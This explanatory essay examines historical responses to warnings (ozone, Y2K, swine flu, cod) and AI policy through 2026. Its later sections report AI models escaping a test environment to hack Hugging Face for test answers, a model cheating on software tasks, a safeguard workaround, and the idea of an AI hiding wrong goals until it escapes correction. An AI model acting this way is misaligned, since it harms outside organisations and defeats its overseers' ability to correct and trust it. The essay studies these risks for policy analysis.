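The climate scientist Michael Mann disputed the criticism in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), contrasting Hausfather's figure of about 3°C for business as usual with the 3–5°C usually cited from IPCC projections. Other researchers defended RCP8.5 because it closely matched total emissions up to that point. But two lower-emission scenarios match the near-term figures better.

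The modellers who designed the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment have since left out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5, which they consider implausible given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Only part of this change is evidence that people responded. Governments passed climate laws, and their subsidies helped make solar panels cheap, but the panels would probably have become somewhat cheaper anyway. The enormous growth in coal use that RCP8.5 assumed may never have been likely.

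The response has also been too small. Current policies would still lead to nearly 3°C of warming by 2100, although governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep it well below 2°C. Anyone who predicted in 2010 that governments would do nothing was wrong, but those who expected them to do enough have also been wrong so far. Many forecasts of the response to AI leave out the middle possibility that people act and the worst outcome becomes unlikely, but serious harm still follows.

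### Counting false alarms

A more systematic approach is to collect many alleged false alarms and check them, as Hansen and Tickner did in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, for a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. An earlier volume had contained only cases of ignored warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none that were suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation.

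For a case to qualify as a false alarm, regulators had to have acted on it, and later evidence had to show with at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of cases adds up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had looked at too few of the risks, or acting on one risk created another | 13 |
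| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 |

The 28 real risks include acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. A 1994 book, published seven years after the Montreal Protocol, treated the ozone problem as an exaggerated scare.

In one of the four genuine false alarms, the US government acted quickly on an uncertain danger. In January 1976, twelve American soldiers fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. Congress provided $135 million within a few months. The pandemic never came, and officials suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. By then, about 40 million people had been vaccinated.

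The decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so if the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth spending $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. One adviser suggested a cheaper plan, which was to make the vaccine and store it until a pandemic began, but officials rejected it because they thought distribution would take too long.

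Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but their evidence does not establish how rare. They began with cases that critics had already called false alarms, mostly from a handful of books, rather than a list of all warnings. More than a third of the cases are still unresolved. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes the 11 alarms that regulators ignored, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, and ignoring those may have been the right response. The review is good evidence that people call many real dangers false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often governments under-respond.

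### Which cases people remember

A disaster that people prevent looks much like one that was never going to happen, while a disaster that follows an ignored warning is hard to forget. Suppose there have been 100 warnings. Forty concerned dangers that were not real. Of the 60 real dangers, people averted 40 and failed to avert 20. These numbers are invented, but they show how three observers could look at the same history and disagree:

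- A sceptic sees that no disaster followed 80 of the warnings, and decides that 80% were false alarms. The correct figure is 40%.
- An optimist credits human effort with all 80, and decides that people avert 80% of dangers. They averted 40 of the 60 real ones, or 67%.
- A pessimist remembers only the 20 disasters, and decides that people never listen.

Even the correct figure of 67% would be evidence of bias only when compared with the share of real dangers that forecasters expected society to avert. An expectation of 50% would have been too pessimistic, and one of 90% too optimistic.

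No representative sample of past warnings exists, but researchers could build one. They would have to choose the warnings by a fixed rule that ignores the outcomes, such as taking every danger in a set of old government risk registers. These are a good source because officials publish them at intervals and include many dangers that never reach the news. For each danger, one group of researchers, without knowing the outcome, would record the projection, its time span and what it assumed about the response. A second group would record what people did and what happened.

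The main difficulty would be estimating what would have happened if nobody had acted. Comparing places that responded early with those that responded late would help, as the dispute over Italy and the Year 2000 problem suggests, though such places usually differ in other ways. If a warning's author did not say what response they expected, researchers could sometimes infer it from speeches, budgets and betting markets of the time.

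For their Ebola review, Chretien and co-authors searched one database for every published model of the epidemic and compared the forecasts with the final counts. Their result covers a single epidemic, but it is more trustworthy than a list of famous mistakes because it includes forgotten forecasts.

### Which cases resemble AI

Without a representative sample of past warnings, a forecaster has to choose which cases to compare with AI, and that choice largely determines the forecast. Ozone depletion and the Year 2000 problem suggest that people will act in time, while the collapse of cod stocks and COVID-19 suggest that they will not. It makes more sense to ask whether AI risk shares the features that helped or hindered the response in each case.

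| Case | How visible the danger was | Time to act | Whether people could repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2014 | Very visible, with regular case counts | Months | They could stop the spread, at the cost of many lives |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Visible, though some programmes were secret | Decades | Rarely, since few countries give up a bomb |
| Ozone layer | Measurable, and vivid after 1985 | Decades | Yes, over several decades |
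| Year 2000 problem | Each owner could test for it | Years, with a fixed deadline | Mostly, by repairing systems after they failed |
| Pandemic preparedness | Well known but abstract until 2020 | Years before, weeks after | Only in part |
| Newfoundland cod | Hidden by misleading catch figures | A few years | Barely, after three decades |
| Climate change | Measurable but gradual | Decades | Very slowly |

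AI is visibly becoming more capable, but the danger of losing control of it is much harder to measure. In that respect, the danger resembles the collapse of cod stocks more than the loss of ozone. Trawlers went on reporting good catches while cod stocks fell, and a company that trains a model to behave well in tests may likewise get steadily better results while the underlying problem grows. If researchers found a measure of the danger that nearly everyone accepted, forecasters should expect a stronger response, more like the response to ozone loss.

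Ozone and nuclear weapons are less reassuring precedents for AI because governments had decades to deal with both. AI capabilities have been growing at a pace closer to that of an epidemic, in which a delay that would normally be harmless can multiply the damage. The fall in Liberia's cases shows that people can change their behaviour within weeks, but they were reacting to deaths in their own towns, and health workers had told them what to do.

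Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for competition between states over AI, since each country had a reason to want the weapons it hoped others would give up. Their slow spread is the best historical evidence against the view that rivalry always prevents restraint. However, the treaties mainly committed countries without the bomb not to acquire it. A limit on advanced AI would have to restrain the countries and companies that are already ahead, and the nuclear powers accepted few limits on themselves until they had built tens of thousands of weapons.

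None of these disasters was irreversible for everyone, as those in the worst AI forecasts would be. Governments strengthened a weak ozone treaty, sent aid to West Africa after months of delay and developed vaccines for a pandemic they had not prepared for. Much of humanity's record of coping with disasters consists of such second attempts, so a forecaster who uses that record to estimate the response to AI has to consider how many attempts there would be.

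## How governments and companies have responded to AI so far

The response to AI is still going on, so nobody can say yet whether it will be adequate. But enough had happened by December 2026 to check some of what forecasters expected of its early stages. It helps to keep apart four things that are easy to lump together:

- attention, when politicians, executives and voters start to talk about a danger
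- proposals, including bills and voluntary promises
- binding rules, which an authority can enforce
- a measured reduction in risk, meaning evidence that the danger is smaller than it would otherwise have been

Durland had asked how much of the attention in 2023 would lead to anything firmer.

### 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump's administration revoked the order on its first day in office and called the requirement overly burdensome, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

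In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but they don't have to be able to shut a model down.

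The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months.

By the end of 2025, California and the EU had binding rules for the most powerful models, and no AI catastrophe had forced them to act. Predictions that governments would do nothing were wrong. But the surviving American rules were weaker than those Biden had ordered and those California's legislature had first passed.

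### June 2026: Washington holds back new models

The Trump administration changed course because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that the model, which it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The news alarmed national security officials and financial regulators, who feared a wave of AI-powered attacks on banks.

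Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI in late May, then signed a nearly identical version on 2 June, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order directed agencies to strengthen federal networks and to build a classified process for testing how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, note that the order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

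Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted much more forcefully by barring anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on 9 June. Amazon had then found a way round the safeguards that let people use Fable to search for security flaws. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it cut off everyone.

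Anthropic called the weakness "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The company still worked with officials on a system to detect and block such attempts, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, Anthropic reportedly agreed in return to look for security risks in its models, collaborate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

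OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers on 26 June, then to everyone on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

These few weeks are the best evidence so far against the view that governments won't act on AI until after a disaster. Officials acted because of an ability that had been demonstrated, although nobody had used either company's model for a major attack. One of the leading companies lost its best model for 18 days as a result.

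Barnett's worry about hasty, badly designed rules also proved justified in those weeks. Officials published no criteria and gave companies no way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described the result as an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. The restrictions addressed only the danger that hackers or foreign governments would misuse a model, and did not cover how companies used their own models internally.

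### The testing body stops publishing

The US government already had experts testing AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw this as a struggle over who would control testing. OpenAI and other companies defended CAISI.

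The centre kept testing models, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decisions about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that a handful of people close to the president made those decisions, and that neither officials nor companies are legally required to listen to the centre.

The order for the US centre for AI safety to stop publishing was supposed to be temporary. In November the centre was still not publishing and had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, between a sixth and an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, depending on the estimate. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework,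 despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

Keeping some test results secret can be reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills might help hackers, but the order covered all of the centre's model assessments. Officials may know more about the risk than they did in May, while researchers, legislators and forecasters outside the government know less.

### July 2026: the Hugging Face breach

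On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an internal test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking, which nobody had told them to do. Hugging Face had spotted and stopped the intrusion by itself, and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

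One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model that the government had held back and then cleared for general release less than two weeks earlier. Officials had worried about what customers might do with it, but the breach happened inside OpenAI, which had weakened the models' refusals for the test. In an earlier warning sign, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

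Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earn at least $500 million a year. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut off these systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Developers would also have to report certain incidents and keep records investigators would need, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

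In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) thinks a kill switch is the wrong remedy and that OpenAI's account encouraged it. OpenAI described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out, while security experts saw a company that had switched off its safeguards and built a poor test environment. Lawmakers who accept OpenAI's account will regulate a machine that is too powerful, and a kill switch is the obvious way to do so. If they blame the company's poor precautions, they will want independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability when outsiders are harmed.

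Klonick adds that the government already had something close to a kill switch, as it had shown with Fable 5 in June. She also thinks a poor choice now would be hard to undo. Europe's rules on website cookies, for instance, mostly produce notices that people click away, but the rules have proved very difficult to replace.

The bill's wording supports her. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the one that prompted it.

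Still, Klonick draws the contrast too sharply. The bill includes incident reporting, one of the measures she wants. The two explanations of the breach are also compatible, because a careless test is more dangerous when the model is more capable. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment into other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. These incidents fit her view that the industry cuts corners, but they also suggest that the models are hard to contain.

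### What the companies did

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down.

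Like the pessimists, the signers give competition as their reason, and they work under it themselves. They wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want neutral rules that would bind all of them at once, and a way to check compliance.

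OpenAI acted on its own to shut down the unreleased model from the breach and restrict researchers' access to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The pause can't have delayed OpenAI much, because it released a far more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around then that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. On 28 September the company held back the next version, Astra 6.1, because it had failed internal safety tests, so the company was not ignoring safety.

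### The autumn

On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to negotiate a joint limit on their pace, which outsiders could verify. They had written the strictest such laws in the country but did not think laws would be fast enough. They wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI's progress "is likely to exceed the current speed of government action". The statement is partly a warning meant to move the companies, but it is also a forecast of under-response from people with no obvious reason to play down their own work.

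The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. Under the accord, each company that trains the most advanced models should monitor those models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Companies should also make sure their models don't break into other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

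Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the accord includes the outside audits that Klonick asked for and clearly covers training. But nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and by November his administration had not said how it would check the companies' compliance. Earlier on the day of the signing, he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

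The European Commission has moved more slowly, but it can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the break-ins, including whether they had affected any European organisations. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

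The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the EU's law will have the same gap as the American bill.

The latest case is more encouraging. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they kept their methods secret. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to move to newer standards faster. Both companies have brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

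This problem is more like the Year 2000 bug than like a loss of control over AI, because the replacement standards already exist and an organisation that delays the switch endangers its own data. The quick response is therefore a reason for optimism about dangers with a known fix, but much weaker evidence of how society would handle dangers without one.

### How much of this is binding

AI no longer lacks public attention. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. More than half of voters in the November midterm elections said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to an exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

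Some of that attention has little to do with catastrophe. Many communities oppose data centres because of electricity bills and pressure on land and water. Trump said the companies he met in September also agreed to give those communities money for schools or help with energy costs. That may satisfy many angry voters without making any model safer.

Members of Congress have proposed many AI bills. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. Eleven other AI bills passed a House committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

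The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. For most of the past two years, the federal government and its allies in Congress have been trying to override such laws, which lawyers call pre-emption:

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
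| December 2025 | An executive order that set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | The task force has not yet won a court ruling |
| February 2026 | A White House letter that called Utah's AI safety bill "unfixable" | The bill died in the state senate |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws | The commission asked for public comments |
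| July 2026 | A clause in the FRONTIER Act against new state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports | One of the bill's two authors now wants to let stricter state laws stand |

None of these attempts has become a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), but they have had some effect. Utah has no such law, and Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over the original. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, seem more likely to protect the state laws.

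The US government held back Fable 5 but was also working to remove rules made by others. The strength of the American response depends on the difference between these two efforts, so a forecaster who counts only new rules would misjudge it.

There is little evidence that anyone has reduced the risk. Anthropic says its new system blocks attempts to get round Fable's safeguards with high accuracy, but this addresses only one weakness in one model. The British government's testing institute has found several weaknesses in both companies' models, and developers can fix a weakness once they know about it. There are few other ways to measure whether the risk has fallen. The main American testing body does not publish its findings, and nobody has said how the accord's audits will become public, if they do. Companies disclosed more incidents in 2026, but this could mean that models misbehaved more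 often, that companies looked harder, or both.

### Hobbhahn's forgotten incidents

In Hobbhahn's story, the public forgets even a deadly AI incident within a week. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, but four months later legislators were still writing bills about it and the European Commission was preparing to investigate. Schubert's criticism of the story was right on this point. Hobbhahn, who now runs a company that tests AI models for safety, said after the breach that it "should be a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously".

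The rest of his story has been more accurate. He expected legislatures to pass no major law in response to such an incident, and none has yet, though four months is a short time to pass one. He also expected measures that were popular but weak. A fair example is a voluntary accord that its own signers will carry out and largely check. Elon Musk, who signed it, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each company grading only its own.

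### Barnett's steady regulation

The change in US AI policy in 2026 fits Barnett's forecast of growing regulation well. The administration had come to office to remove AI rules, but it began to restrict models within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. Its reasons were about national security, and would probably have persuaded any government to act.

The response has not been steady, though. One president's order lasted 15 months before the next president revoked it, and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. In June, the officials who knew most about testing models had little say, although Barnett had also thought governments would often follow the advice of well-informed experts.

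His forecast that the United States will require sensible tests for deception before 2035 has not yet come true. The June order concerns cyberattacks, and the accord's monitoring of alignment is voluntary.

### The pessimists' minimal or misdirected reaction

The US government has restricted particular models before any disaster, although Soares had doubted that governments would restrict AI even after a warning shot. But it has not restricted the development of more capable models. Even Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, said in October that slowing AI development was not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. MIRI wants a halt, and by that standard the response is still close to nothing.

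Forecasters should therefore lower the probability they give to no response, and add nearly all of the difference to a partial response rather than a strong one.

The four mechanisms behind the pessimists' view have fared differently:

| Mechanism | Evidence for it in 2026 | Evidence against it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Company employees say that nobody can slow down alone, and Trump gives the American lead as a reason not to restrict AI | OpenAI paused some work and held back a model while its rivals carried on |
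| Costs now, benefits later | Congress has passed no major safety law, and the testing body's budget is tiny | Three states passed safety laws before any great harm |
| Disagreement about incidents | Observers of the breach variously saw impressive models, dangerous models and a careless company | OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and both parties in Congress took the breach seriously |
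| Action on the wrong problem | The Kill Switch Act may not cover the breach that led to it | A new version of the FRONTIER Act would cover AI that helps to build its successors, which has not yet caused an incident |

Competition has the most support, because the people who describe it are competing themselves. OpenAI's restraint is weak evidence against it, because the pause was short and the company still released a major model within about six weeks of disclosing the breach.

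The evidence on misdirected action is more mixed than Klonick's article suggests. The first reactions to Mythos and to the breach were aimed at whatever had just frightened people, but the later proposals are broader. A new version of the FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure rules for AI research done by AI systems, the danger that most worried the signers of "Pacing the Frontier". The new version is still an outline, and the bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

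Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members take their seats on 3 January. The bill would create a binding rule in the United States, but as written it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. If legislators amend it to cover internal tests, the argument that action on AI is misdirected will be weaker.

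## Whether a response would come in time and be enough

Barnett and Colbourn could expect the same AI laws and still disagree about the risk, because they disagree about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. People can also disagree about whether dangerous systems will arrive before anyone can enforce the laws.

In a made-up example, four forecasters all give an 80% chance that governments will pass a strong safety law, and all put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if no such law takes effect in time. They differ on takeoff speed, which affects whether the law takes effect in time, and on how much risk remains if it does.

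| Forecaster's view | Chance that the law, if passed, is in time | Risk with a timely law | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, easier problem | 90% | 5% | 14.8% |
| Slow takeoff, harder problem | 90% | 25% | 29.2% |
| Fast takeoff, easier problem | 30% | 5% | 31.6% |
| Fast takeoff, harder problem | 30% | 25% | 36.4% |

Changing either belief in the first row roughly doubles the total, although all four forecasters agree about politics. Someone who saw only the first and last totals would probably think the more worried forecaster trusted legislators less.

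### Rules that tighten as evidence builds up

Barnett's forecast that governments will keep tightening AI rules depends on his view that AI will improve gradually and visibly. If it does, legislators will have time to amend a poor first law, as governments did with the ozone treaty.

Data from inside AI companies give this view some support. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares figures from OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based forecasts, and concludes that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than real work.

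The researcher Ege Erdil also expects a slower transition, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert. His opponent put the chance above 50%. Both thought either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

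### Why a few months may not be enough

That opponent was Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), he gave the end of 2028 as his median date for fully automating AI research. He expects progress after that to be so fast that developers would have only months to solve alignment without a deliberate slowdown.

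He thinks this is too short mainly because some failures stay hidden. A capable AI with the wrong goals may realise that its developers would correct it, and behave well until they no longer can. Developers can fix a problem like the Hugging Face breach because they can see it, but they may have no quick test for hidden goals.

Kokotajlo also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training with a different design. Safety measures may themselves add to development time.

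These are good reasons to distrust a plan that allows three months, but they don't establish how long would be enough. Kokotajlo is unsure, but he thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. A billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking at 100 times human speed, might finish it in a few years.

A lot depends on whether developers can build the first trustworthy AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how future AI systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that most current systems seem fairly nice. Modest rules may be enough if that good behaviour carries over to more capable systems, but a system hiding its goals would seem nice too.

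Someone can also think the problem is solvable and still want more time. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make AI's risks very small, and that companies need to slow down to make those choices.

### How fast AI is improving at Anthropic

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz quotes these conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

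The public evidence is mainly an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Staff reported that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these quick, informal answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

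The estimate could be too high, because an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement or because progress in the earlier period was unusually slow. It could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

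The finding fits Barnett's picture in that progress is still continuous, but progress is also faster, and outsiders could not easily see the change. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the acceleration appears only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Regulators can't tighten rules in response to evidence that stays inside a company.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since brought their forecast forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It draws more on the METR report than on any other single source, so the two are not independent evidence.

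Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. In February, they estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. By November they thought AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when such an AI arrives later.

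### When a two-year rule is too slow

As a hypothetical example, suppose that at the old pace of AI progress, 36 months would pass between a clear warning and the point at which the danger becomes irreversible, and that governments need 24 months to pass a rule and begin enforcing it. Enforcement would begin a year before the danger becomes irreversible. If AI progresses twice as fast, the 36 months shrink to 18, and enforcement begins six months too late, even though governments act just as quickly.

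The rule is in time if:

months to pass and enforce it ≤ months available at the old pace ÷ speed-up

With these numbers, the rule arrives in time only if progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5 or less. METR's range covers both outcomes. At 1.3 times the old pace, the available time would be almost 28 months and the rule would arrive nearly four months early, while at 3 times the old pace, the available time would be 12 months and the rule would arrive a year late. If progress kept accelerating, there would be even less time. For example, if progress were already twice as fast and its pace doubled again over the following year, the available time would be about 12 months.

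The calculation assumes that the danger depends on the kind of progress METR measured, at one company and on well-specified tasks. If it depends more on the messy work that Naam describes, the time available may have shrunk much less.

Real laws often take longer than two years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, so their delay was shorter. California was faster. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its weaker successor, SB 53, came into force 23 months later.

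People may also recognise a warning late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months later, in November. If AI progress runs at double speed, a four-month delay allows eight months of progress at the old pace.

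### Ways to act sooner

Governments can act much faster with powers they already have. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. An emergency order like this could hold back a danger while legislators write a more durable law, but only if officials know what to restrict.

Companies can act before any law exists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188* that the White House accord later that month gave companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. By November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

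In the example, a slowdown could give the two-year rule enough time. If companies ran at double speed for six months and then returned to the old pace, the time available would be 30 months instead of 18. They could wait up to 12 months before slowing down, and the rule would still arrive just in time. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. METR's assessment, which was under way when Amodei made his appeal, found Anthropic moving about twice as fast as before, although a few weeks may be too short for a change to show.

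Legislators could also prepare rules in advance, as Chatham House recommends. Suppose drafting and negotiation take 8 of the 24 months, passing the rule takes 6 and setting up enforcement takes 10. Having a finished draft would cut the total to 16 months, which is soon enough even at double speed. The draft would not help if parliament rejected it, or if the regulator had no staff who could test a model.

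Without a draft, legislators would have to start at least six months before the warning became clear, while the evidence was still disputed. Yudkowsky argues, in his fire alarm argument, that people find it hard to act on such evidence.

### What a badly aimed rule costs

A quick but inadequate response can delay an adequate one. Suppose a government adopts an emergency rule within 3 months of a warning, but it covers only models on public sale. Officials take another 9 months to accept that the danger comes from models inside the companies, and then need 24 months for a new rule. The second rule takes effect 36 months after the warning, which is just in time at the old pace but 18 months late at double speed.

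This mistake would be easy to make. Anthropic's acceleration comes mainly from models it has not released, so a government that only held back releases would not affect that source. It might even make matters slightly worse if the company moved computing power from customers to research.

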